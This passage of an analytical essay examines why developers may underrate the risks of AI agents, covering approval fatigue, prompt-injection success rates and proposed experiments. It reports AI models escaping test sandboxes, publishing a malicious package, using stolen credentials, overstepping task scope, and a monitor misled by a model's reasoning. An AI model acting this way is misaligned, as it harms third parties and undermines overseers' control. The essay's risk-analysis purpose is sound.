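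The analogy is also imperfect. NASA's engineers had a design that was supposed to keep hot gas away from the seals, and they could inspect the recovered boosters for damage after a flight. Many companies that deploy agents have never decided how often an agent may follow a stranger's instructions, so it isn't clear what they would be deviating from. They also get less warning than NASA did, because a hijacked agent that does no visible harm may leave no evidence like a scorched seal for them to misread.

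Relaxing oversight can also be reasonable. If an outside firm has attacked an agent hundreds of times without success, the company using it has some evidence that it can stop requiring approval for each command. Three months without incident would be very little evidence on their own. Unless records of developers relaxing oversight include the reasons, researchers can't tell these cases apart.

### How habituation differs from the inverse relation

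The inverse relation is about perceived benefit: of two agents with the same history, the more useful one seems safer. Habituation is about uneventful exposure, so that of two equally useful agents, the one that has run for longer without trouble seems safer. A simple formula keeps them apart:

perceived risk = starting estimate − *c* × perceived benefit − *h* × uneventful exposure

Here *c* means the same as before, and *h* is how much each uneventful session lowers perceived risk beyond what the session justifies as evidence. Real judgments are surely less tidy than this, and perceived risk can't keep falling forever. But a developer with a large *h* and a *c* of zero would underrate the risk of old agents without being swayed by how useful they are. Familiarity might also reduce *b*, how much the developer minds a given risk. The risk rating would then stay high and only the behaviour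 would change, as with drivers who accept that they could be seriously injured.

Habituation and the inverse relation predict complacency about different agents. For example, a company might have a clumsy, annoying program that has filed its expense claims for a year, and a brilliant coding agent that a developer installed this morning. Habituation would make people too relaxed about the expenses program, while the inverse relation would make them too relaxed about the coding agent.

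Most real agents are harder to classify, because people use the ones they find useful. An agent that saves its owner ten hours a week will soon have a long clean record as well, and it would be hard to tell from a survey of developers whether the time saved or the clean record had lowered the owner's risk rating. Simply working with an agent every day may also make people like it more, in which case habituation would operate partly through the affect heuristic.

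In the experiment proposed earlier, two groups of developers hear that the same agent saves different amounts. The experiment could separate the inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk from habituation if each developer also supervised either 10 or 500 simulated sessions, all without incident. Everyone would first see the same results from a large test of attacks on the agent, so the extra sessions would add almost no information about its security. Lower risk ratings among developers told of the bigger saving would be evidence of the inverse relation, and lower ratings after 500 sessions would be evidence of habituation. The researchers should also ask each developer which permissions the agent ought to have. If developers granted more permissions after 500 sessions than after 10 but rated the risk the same, they would have become more willing to accept it.

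## What is observed of developers and agent security

People who use AI coding agents approve almost everything the agents ask to do. In one experiment, paid testers also approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted among the harmless ones. These approvals don't reveal what anyone believes, because someone who approves a dangerous command may think it is safe or may not have read it.

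To establish that developers underrate the risk, researchers would have to compare developers' estimates with a measured rate of harm. No known study of agents has done this. Evidence about beliefs, behaviour and actual harm mostly comes from different groups of people.

### Confidence in AI-written code

The best-known study to measure both confidence and security looked at an older kind of tool, the AI coding assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks to do with or without an assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

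*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises an experiment with 47 participants, whose programming experience varied widely, and five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants who trusted the AI assistant less and engaged more with their prompts wrote more secure code. Trust may have made the others careless, but it is also possible that skilled programmers trust an assistant less and would have written better code anyway.

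The result is now mainly of historical interest. The assistant was OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, which could suggest code but could not run it, read email or browse the web. Today's models write much better code, so a programmer with the same confidence might now be right. Judging whether your own code has a flaw is also different from judging whether a stranger can take control of your agent. And perceived benefit may not have caused the overconfidence, since participants may just have overestimated how good the assistant was at security.

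*Usage, Effects and Requirements* describes a study in which developers mistrusted the security of AI output but rarely found problems in it. Either they were too suspicious or they didn't look hard enough. The same review reports that organisations worry mainly about privacy and data leaks, not about flaws in the generated code. Those worries are sensible for agents, but a manager who imagines an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot may not consider that a stranger could email instructions to the company's agent.

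What people say in an interview may also differ from what they do at work. *From Preventive to Reactive* (May 2026) tried to capture both. In sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers interviewed developers about how they keep their work secure, then looked at what they do when AI assistance is readily available. As its title indicates, the researchers describe a change from preventing security problems to reacting to them. A developer who looks for flaws after the AI has written the code, instead of planning around them, could still be just as worried about them, so the change in habits does not by itself show that developers perceive less risk.

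The researchers also criticize earlier work on coding assistants for concentrating on productivity, usability and learning and treating security as peripheral. If so, developers who follow that research have read far more about the tools' benefits than their dangers. The Oregon students who read only about benefits were in a similar position and lowered their risk ratings slightly.

### Approving what the agent asks

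Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. On most individual and team plans, it now starts in auto mode and checks its own actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93 percent of permission requests and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

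A high approval rate is not alarming in itself. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9 percent of all requests, and a reviewer who noticed only one dangerous request in seven would approve 99.99 percent. It would be very hard to tell the two apart by their approval rates.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude's proposed plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests, and infers that they scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

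Measuring how often people notice a dangerous request is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

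| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode would have let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. For this group, human review would have added very little to the automatic check.

The testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own work, because they were using a test environment and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be more careful than usual. Nobody appears to have asked the testers how risky they thought the commands were, so a tester who misjudged the command and one who clicked without reading it count as the same failure.

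Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Growing used to harmless requests would explain this difference, but testers who click quickly also get through more requests, so those who saw 50 may have been less attentive from the start. The artificiality of the setting can't easily explain the difference, because it was the same throughout.

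As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as one allowing every Python program. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A user who writes such a rule to avoid approving every test run may not realise how much it permits.

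A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission requests. This is reasonable in a well-isolated sandbox but much worse on a work laptop full of passwords, and the published figure does not separate the two cases. Still, everyone who writes a rule or selects a mode is configuring an AI system, so these figures describe technologists, unlike those for the paid testers.

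Anthropic published the August figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In the same announcement, it told customers that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. Customers heard together that the setting was safer and more useful, so if they now rate its risk as low, it will be hard to tell whether the safety data or the productivity figure persuaded them.

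### Experienced users

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent, according to a summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki.

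According to the same summary, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of 9 percent compared with about 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. So although their behavior resembles the habituation described in the experiments on near misses, they may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. That could be a better use of attention than reading dozens of harmless requests, but an interruption may come too late to stop an email from being sent.

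In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic gave two explanations for the gradual rise. It suggested that trust built up steadily, but it could also partly reflect users changing the default to suit their preference for independence. People who found the agent useless or frightening had probably given up long before their 750th session, so some of the difference may come from who stayed rather than from any change in attitude.

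The study's main conclusion was that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But the competition to hijack agents showed that a capable model can still be vulnerable to attack, so the conclusion does not necessarily mean that developers are too cautious.

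### How often something goes wrong

Whether it is a mistake to stop checking an agent depends heavily on the agent. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, the outside firm whose attacks on auto mode all failed, also attacked agents with permission requests switched off and no additional safeguards. On average, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, the counterpart of auto mode, reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.83 percent.

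Suppose two developers both switched off permission requests that month, and both guessed that one attack in 100 would succeed. The developer using Claude would have overestimated the risk by a factor of about 11, while the one using GPT-5.6 Sol would have underestimated it by a factor of 19. Neither figure is a reliable guide to today's agents, because the test used a single browser integration and companies have since released newer models. The attackers had also refined their methods against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made the newer Claude models look worse.

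Prompt injection remains a problem despite figures like 0.09 percent. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Defences that companies reported as strong have done worse when independent researchers attacked them, most recently in the attack on auto mode that TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes.

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's internal log of such events includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code base, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were trying to do what the user wanted but went further than the user would have allowed. A developer who thinks only about hackers could correctly rate prompt injection as unlikely and still underestimate the total risk.

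In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers tested auto mode on 52 real actions of this overeager kind, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few actions, the true rate could be about 9 to 30 percent. The engineers called auto mode a clear improvement for someone who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. By August the company had concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user. Both statements can be true if few users review carefully, as the experiment with planted commands suggests.

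The best evidence from real work is a comparison of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm, at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

These rates cover only sessions that already looked suspicious, so they do not give the chance of disaster in an ordinary session. Anthropic also did not assign people to one mode or the other. People who choose manual approval may be working on more delicate systems, so their sessions would have more serious consequences even if they were equally careful. Still, people in the manual sessions could refuse each harmful action that required approval, and 6.3 percent of those flagged sessions ended in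 serious unrequested harm.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI developers discovered that they had misjudged a danger in their own tests. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

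Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff had assumed the test machines could not reach the internet. Claude was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network and was told that it had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that had built the test environment, knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the machines with access.

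In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's passwords and keys to get further into its systems.

Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". That judgment would have been reasonable if the environment had been sealed. The low estimate rested on a false belief about a network connection. This error is much more specific than a general feeling that AI is safe, and people who disliked the models could have made it too.

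No one noticed the incidents for months. The earliest of the three dated from April, and in August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. If such runs occurred at random, someone who carefully watched 5,000 runs would have had about an 81 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The staff had a long record of tests that appeared clean, but some of them were not.

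In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide campaign to strengthen its defences because its security team thought its exposure was growing faster than its protection. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, the company admitted that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other firms' environments. For those, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

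Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed some accurate warnings as false alarms. Automated monitors had flagged flaws in the environments that the company uses to train its models, and the flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. This resembles approval fatigue, except that these reviewers were specialists whose job was to check the warnings. The company did not report whether they were overworked, had seen too many earlier false alarms, or wanted to keep a useful environment.

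In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, arguing that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of this explanation after finding that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and had been willing to cause harm to complete the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

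Anthropic attributed the mistake to haste, which is enough to explain it. The company published its first account within a week of finding the incidents, and some of the runs contained more than 30 hours of activity. People who like their product might well prefer an explanation that blames the test environment, but the published accounts can't show whether perceived benefit played a part. They include no staff risk estimates from before the incidents and no measure of how useful staff thought the models were.

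The investigation also revealed a weakness in a monitor designed to catch sabotage and recklessness. It would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anyone who had relied on that monitor when estimating the residual risk would have underestimated it, however they felt about the model.

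### A connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise, with the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is.

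Here the evaluators cannot have overlooked the connection, though they may have misjudged what the model would do with it. This is also a poor example of commercial enthusiasm, because they were not selling the model and their work is to find out how dangerous AI systems are. An internet connection does benefit an evaluator by making a test more realistic. In its July report, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk, but the existence of this trade-off is not evidence that the benefit made the risk seem smaller.

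Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes less serious cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

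Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that in a routine exercise on July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The exercise's designers had apparently not considered that a random page might have a form with consequences, or had expected the model to stop before submitting it. Nothing in the account suggests that they dismissed the risk because they thought the exercise was valuable.

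Meta and Google had cases similar to the break-ins in 2026. Skilled people at several companies thus put models into situations that were more dangerous than they had expected. But these are only the cases that companies found and disclosed. Tests in which staff correctly judged the environment to be safe do not produce incident reports, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often developers underestimate a risk.

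### Developers who publish the risk

Many people who build agents are open about the danger. OpenAI said that prompt injection, a weakness in its own products, may never be fully solved. Anthropic's engineers published the 17 percent miss rate when they announced auto mode, and asked users to keep the remaining risk in mind. Even when the company made auto mode the default, it recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

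Developers have also submitted a low risk estimate to outside scrutiny. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimates a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Reviews by colleagues and by METR were published with the report. The incidents of 2026 do not refute the estimate, which concerned catastrophic outcomes and the models in use in the summer of 2025. But they show that a model can do serious damage well short of a catastrophe, so a reader who took "very low" to cover everything an agent might do would have been misled.

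Companies can publish such warnings to build trust, satisfy a regulator or shift responsibility to customers, even if their staff aren't worried. Those motives don't easily explain the April security campaign, which delayed products that Anthropic wanted to sell. Anthropic's security staff thought the danger was growing and persuaded the company to spend money addressing it.

The people who write the warnings may also be different from those who click through the permission requests. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tiring of permission requests and moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. Someone at Gusto thought this was dangerous enough to change the company's settings. The engineers may have agreed but carried on anyway, as Willison does, or they may have thought the checks were pointless.

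## Whether perceived benefit explains the underrating

Developers might underrate the risk of an AI agent because they find it useful, but at least five other explanations could account for the same low rating. Researchers have studied several of these explanations in other groups, including auditors, loan officers and cloud providers, but nobody appears to have compared them in people who build agents. The explanations make different predictions about what would change a developer's estimate, so an experiment could distinguish between them.

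| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | Risk estimates fall when developers learn that the agent is more useful, even if they gain nothing from it |
| Self-interest and competition | Estimates fall when a low answer pays, and improve when an accurate answer pays |
| Missing knowledge | Errors shrink after instruction |
| Habituation | Estimates fall as uneventful sessions accumulate |
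| Optimism and felt control | Developers rate their own agent as safer than an identical one that somebody else runs |
| Accepted trade-off | Estimates are accurate, and developers deploy the agent anyway |

Perceived benefit has the clearest causal evidence. People who read about the advantages of nuclear power or natural gas rated its risk lower within minutes. They had nothing to gain from a low rating and no time to get used to the technology, so neither self-interest nor habituation can explain the drop. But they were laypeople, whereas developers usually do have something to gain, and that may influence them more than reading a paragraph about benefits would.

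### A stake in the answer

How professionals are paid can change the risk they report. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013) reports an experiment in which commercial bank loan officers, many with years of experience, rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than under pay for performance. An engineering team that earns its bonus by shipping agents may be in a similar position. However, a loan officer who wants to approve a loan has a reason to report a low risk whatever he believes, so the ratings may not reveal his private judgment.

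In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to measure the private judgment separately. In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a confidential valuation. They knew they would earn an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure from a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel's figure was $14 million.

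After reading the same information, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business from the client, but these differences had no detectable effect on the size of the bias. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias the advisers, though there were only about nine of them for each combination of side and pay scheme, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

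The advisers knew they were biased but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. In a follow-up experiment in which every adviser earned a flat fee, 57 percent bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25 percent were right. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the general process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

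Actual auditors showed a smaller effect. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. These auditors had strong reasons to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The effect was no smaller among more experienced auditors.

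A developer who argues for an agent in a planning meeting and then fills in its risk assessment has the same two roles as those advisers. If the result of the valuation experiment carries over, the developer will believe their own low risk estimate, and a small reward for accuracy won't correct it. But the experiment offered every adviser that reward, so it can't show whether the bias would have been worse without one. The reward was also only three dollars, much less than a developer might lose by delaying a launch.

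### Optimism about one's own systems

Information-systems executives are the survey participants who most resemble people approving agent deployments. Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012) found in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management* that such executives considered their own organisations less vulnerable to security threats than others. The difference was larger when the executives compared themselves with distant firms that shared less information with them, and it was also related to how controllable they thought the threats were. The same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in ordinary computer users, in *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (2005).

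People who sell a service may also underestimate its risks. In *Cloud Computing Providers' Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks*, Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann (2013) followed cloud providers over time and concluded that the providers significantly underestimated their services' exposure to security risks. Overconfidence in their own company's control was a major factor, and the more optimistic providers were less inclined to add safeguards. A developer who wrote an agent's instructions and chose its tools may feel similarly in control of it, even though a stranger's email can override those instructions.

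Most companies can be right to think themselves safer than average. If one company in ten has ten breaches a year and the rest have none, the average is one, and nine in ten are below it. *Taking stock of unrealistic optimism* (2013), a review, concludes that the methodological criticisms of this research apply mainly to comparisons made across a whole group, and are less damaging than they seem even there. Comparing one provider's estimate with that provider's actual record would avoid the problem. This was hard to do for cloud services because there was little historical data on how likely or costly failures were, as *Perceptual Incongruence on Cloud Security* (Loske et al., 2014) points out. The paper also describes customers who remained highly sceptical although independent experts had said that suitable protections existed. When providers are confident and customers are worried, we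 can't tell from that difference alone which side is wrong.

If perceived benefit explains the underrating, technologists will also underrate the risk of a competitor's useful agent, which they would not do if the cause were optimism about their own control.

### Ignorance and uneventful use

People can underrate a risk simply because they lack information, even if they have no benefit in mind. Anthropic's staff believed that their test machines couldn't reach the internet, and that belief was enough to make the 2026 tests look safe. Ignorance can also make people too pessimistic. Anyone who guessed in July that one attack in 100 would succeed against the latest Claude models would have guessed too high.

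If ignorance were the whole explanation, we might expect developers to overestimate risk about as often as they underestimate it. But underestimates would be more common if most of what developers don't know would raise their estimates. That may be true of prompt injection, since nobody can allow for an attack they have never heard of. A better test is to teach developers how the attacks work. If ignorance is the whole explanation, their estimates should then improve by about the same amount however much they like the agent. If enthusiasts still gave lower estimates afterwards, ignorance could not be the only cause.

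If habituation explains the underrating, the same agent should seem safer in December than in June, even if it has become no more useful. The best evidence for habituation comes from the near-miss experiments.

### Knowing the risk and deploying anyway

Developers may also judge the risk correctly and accept it, as Willison seems to. CREST's commentary on security behaviour suggests a way to recognise such people. It draws on research into unlawful file-sharing, which found that downloaders thought about the music they would get, not the law. Lawsuits did little to stop them. By CREST's account, the practice began to decline because of cheap legal services such as Spotify and iTunes.

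If developers grant wide permissions for convenience, an equally convenient restricted mode should likewise change what they grant much more than warnings do, which should have very little effect. But a developer who never thinks about a danger hasn't accepted it as Willison has. A researcher would have to ask developers to estimate the risk to find out whether they have accepted it or never thought about it.

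The trade-off is more troubling when other people bear the loss. Schneier on Security's *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security* calls for new obligations on cloud vendors to disclose their design trade-offs and the resulting risks. Without such disclosure, a vendor could estimate a risk correctly and still accept it when its customers would have refused.

Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that people invested more in the same opportunity, and were significantly more optimistic about its success, if its failure could harm somebody else. The usual economic account explains the extra investment but not the optimism, because being able to pass losses to others gives a person a reason to take more risk but no reason to misjudge it. The researchers attribute the optimism to people's desire to think well of themselves,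 which is hard to do while gambling with another person's money unless the gamble looks good.

Self-justification might also lead a developer to think an attack less likely when the mailbox holds customers' secrets than when it holds the developer's own. The agent saves the same time in both cases, so perceived benefit would not explain the difference. An accurate estimate would then be a sign of an accepted trade-off only when the developer or the developer's employer stands to lose, because self-justification could distort the estimate when customers stand to lose.

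### How much perceived benefit could account for

In the replication by Efendić and colleagues, reading a paragraph about benefits lowered perceived risk by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 7 percent of the scale's range. Allowing for sampling error alone, the average could be between 0.52 and 0.72 points. If a developer rates an agent's risk at 2 when a fair rating would be 7, a shift of 0.62 would account for about an eighth of the error.

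Using an agent every day might raise its perceived benefit more than reading one paragraph about it does. In the replication, each extra point of perceived benefit lowered perceived risk by about 0.2 points. If that rate held along the whole scale, which nobody has checked, someone who gave an agent the highest benefit rating would rate its risk about 1.9 points lower than someone who gave it the lowest. That would still leave most of a five-point error unexplained.

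How much the shift changes the estimated chance of harm depends on how people use the scale. Suppose a 10 means certainty, a 1 means a chance of one in a million, and each additional point multiplies the chance by the same amount. A drop of 0.62 points then divides the estimate by about 2.6. If a 1 means one in a thousand instead, the same drop divides it by about 1.6.

Errors of this size matter when a decision is close. In the earlier example, a filter that cost $10,000 a year would halve an expected loss of $50,000. A developer who underestimated the loss by a factor of 2.6 would put it at about $19,000, expect to save a little less than $10,000, and turn down the filter. One who underestimated it by a factor of 1.6 would still buy the filter.

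Taking a side seems to have a larger effect than reading about benefits. In the valuation experiment, the two groups of advisers were $7.8 million apart, or 26 percent of the $30 million price range covered by the pay formula. In the follow-up they were $5.2 million apart, or 17 percent. People who read the high-benefit texts rated the risk 0.48 points lower than those who read the low-benefit ones, a difference of about 5 percent of the rating scale. This comparison is very rough, since valuing a company is not much like rating a power station, and advising one side of a sale invites partisanship. But it is a reason to doubt that perceived benefit is the main cause when someone whose job is to get an agent deployed makes a large error. Perceived benefit seems more likely to add modestly to the effects of the other causes.

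### When the benefit is also overrated

Developers can be wrong about how useful a tool is. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it.

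Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning experts 38 percent, although Becker and colleagues offered them up to $50 for accuracy. An expert who gave the average answer would have earned about $20. The study had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether the money made the predictions more accurate.

The trial's results are now dated because its participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Those who had taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. The estimates probably understate the speedup, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't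 want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

Developers also had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

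More recent measurements find larger gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff on the tasks they did with Claude Code, using an AI model to estimate how long each task would otherwise have taken. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what the others achieved in eight. For Anthropic's research as a whole, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending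 on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The tools are useful, but people may still overstate how useful. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). The researchers looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. They could inspect the published work of two, and were confident that both had exaggerated. Gains can also shrink before a product is finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026),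 a study of 718 companies, found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that output rose by less because people took longer to review the code.

None of these studies measured perceived risk. They are relevant because the inverse relation depends on perceived benefit rather than measured benefit. A developer in the 2025 trial who thought AI was saving time could have felt safer because of a benefit that did not exist.

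### An experiment to separate the explanations

The earlier proposals for testing benefit information and habituation could be parts of one larger experiment. The participants would be working developers who configure agents or approve their deployment. They would all read the same description of an agent, including its model, tools, data and safeguards, and see the results of the same 20 attacks on it. If all 20 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, which leaves plenty of room for feelings to influence an estimate. A security firm would already have run another 2,000 attacks and sealed the results, and each developer would forecast how many had succeeded.

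Chance would decide what else each developer experienced:

- Some would read that the agent saves its owner $120,000 a year, some that it saves $20,000, and some, as a control, nothing about savings.
- Half would receive a flat fee, and half would earn more for a more accurate forecast.
- Half would first write a case for deploying the agent, with a bonus if a panel approved it.
- Half would configure the agent themselves, ending up with exactly the settings that everyone else received ready-made.
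- Half would supervise 10 uneventful simulated sessions, and half would supervise 500.

After the first forecast, half the developers would also take a short course on prompt injection, and everyone would forecast again. Finally, each developer would recommend permissions for the agent. A developer who forecast the rate accurately and still recommended full access would have accepted the risk.

METR paid its experts according to the squared difference between their forecast and the truth, but that rule works badly for rare events. If the true rate is 5 percent and a developer forecasts 1 percent, the squared difference is 0.0016, so the developer loses only eight cents of a $50 prize. A better rule would deduct, say, $10 for each factor of two between the forecast and the true rate. The same developer would then lose about $23.

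Paying developers for the accuracy of a specific forecast would also discourage net ratings. If developers who read about the larger saving gave lower forecasts even when paid for accuracy, they probably believed them, but if they did so only when paid a flat fee, they probably knew their forecasts were too low.

The experiment would need many more developers than METR's trials had. If individual forecasts typically differ from the average by a factor of five, detecting a difference of a factor of 1.5 between two groups would take about 250 developers in each, or 750 for the three versions of the benefit information. The other comparisons could use the same people. Recruiting that many would probably be possible but not easy, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed for its survey responded.

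Reading about a saving is still a weak substitute for experiencing one. A smaller group of developers could work for a day with either a fast or a slow model, as in METR's November pilot, and then forecast attacks on the agent they had just used. The researchers would have to choose two models with nearly equal resistance to attack and tell the developers so, because otherwise the faster model might actually be safer.

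## Trials of ways to correct individual judgment

Programmers deliver more secure work when the client explicitly asks for security. This is the best-supported remedy that seems likely to carry over to AI agents, and it may work without changing how risky the programmers think the task is. Exercises meant to improve judgment itself, such as imagining that a project has failed, make people less confident, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy. No known trial has tested any of these remedies on people deciding what an agent may do.

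Lowering people's confidence can make their judgment worse. Suppose an exercise had worried the two developers in the July 2026 example enough to double their guesses of how often attacks would succeed. The one using GPT-5.6 Sol, who had guessed too low, would have moved closer to the measured rate, but the one using Claude, who had guessed too high, would have moved further from it. Researchers who measure only whether people worry more can't distinguish these two results.

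### Thinking longer or differently

CREST recommends giving security staff enough time, structured tools for assessing risk, and personal accountability, because people who feel anonymous may rely more on their feelings. It reports no trial of these measures. Finucane and colleagues' time-pressure experiment and King and Slovic's listing exercise both suggest that careful thought weakens the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but neither measured whether the ratings became more accurate.

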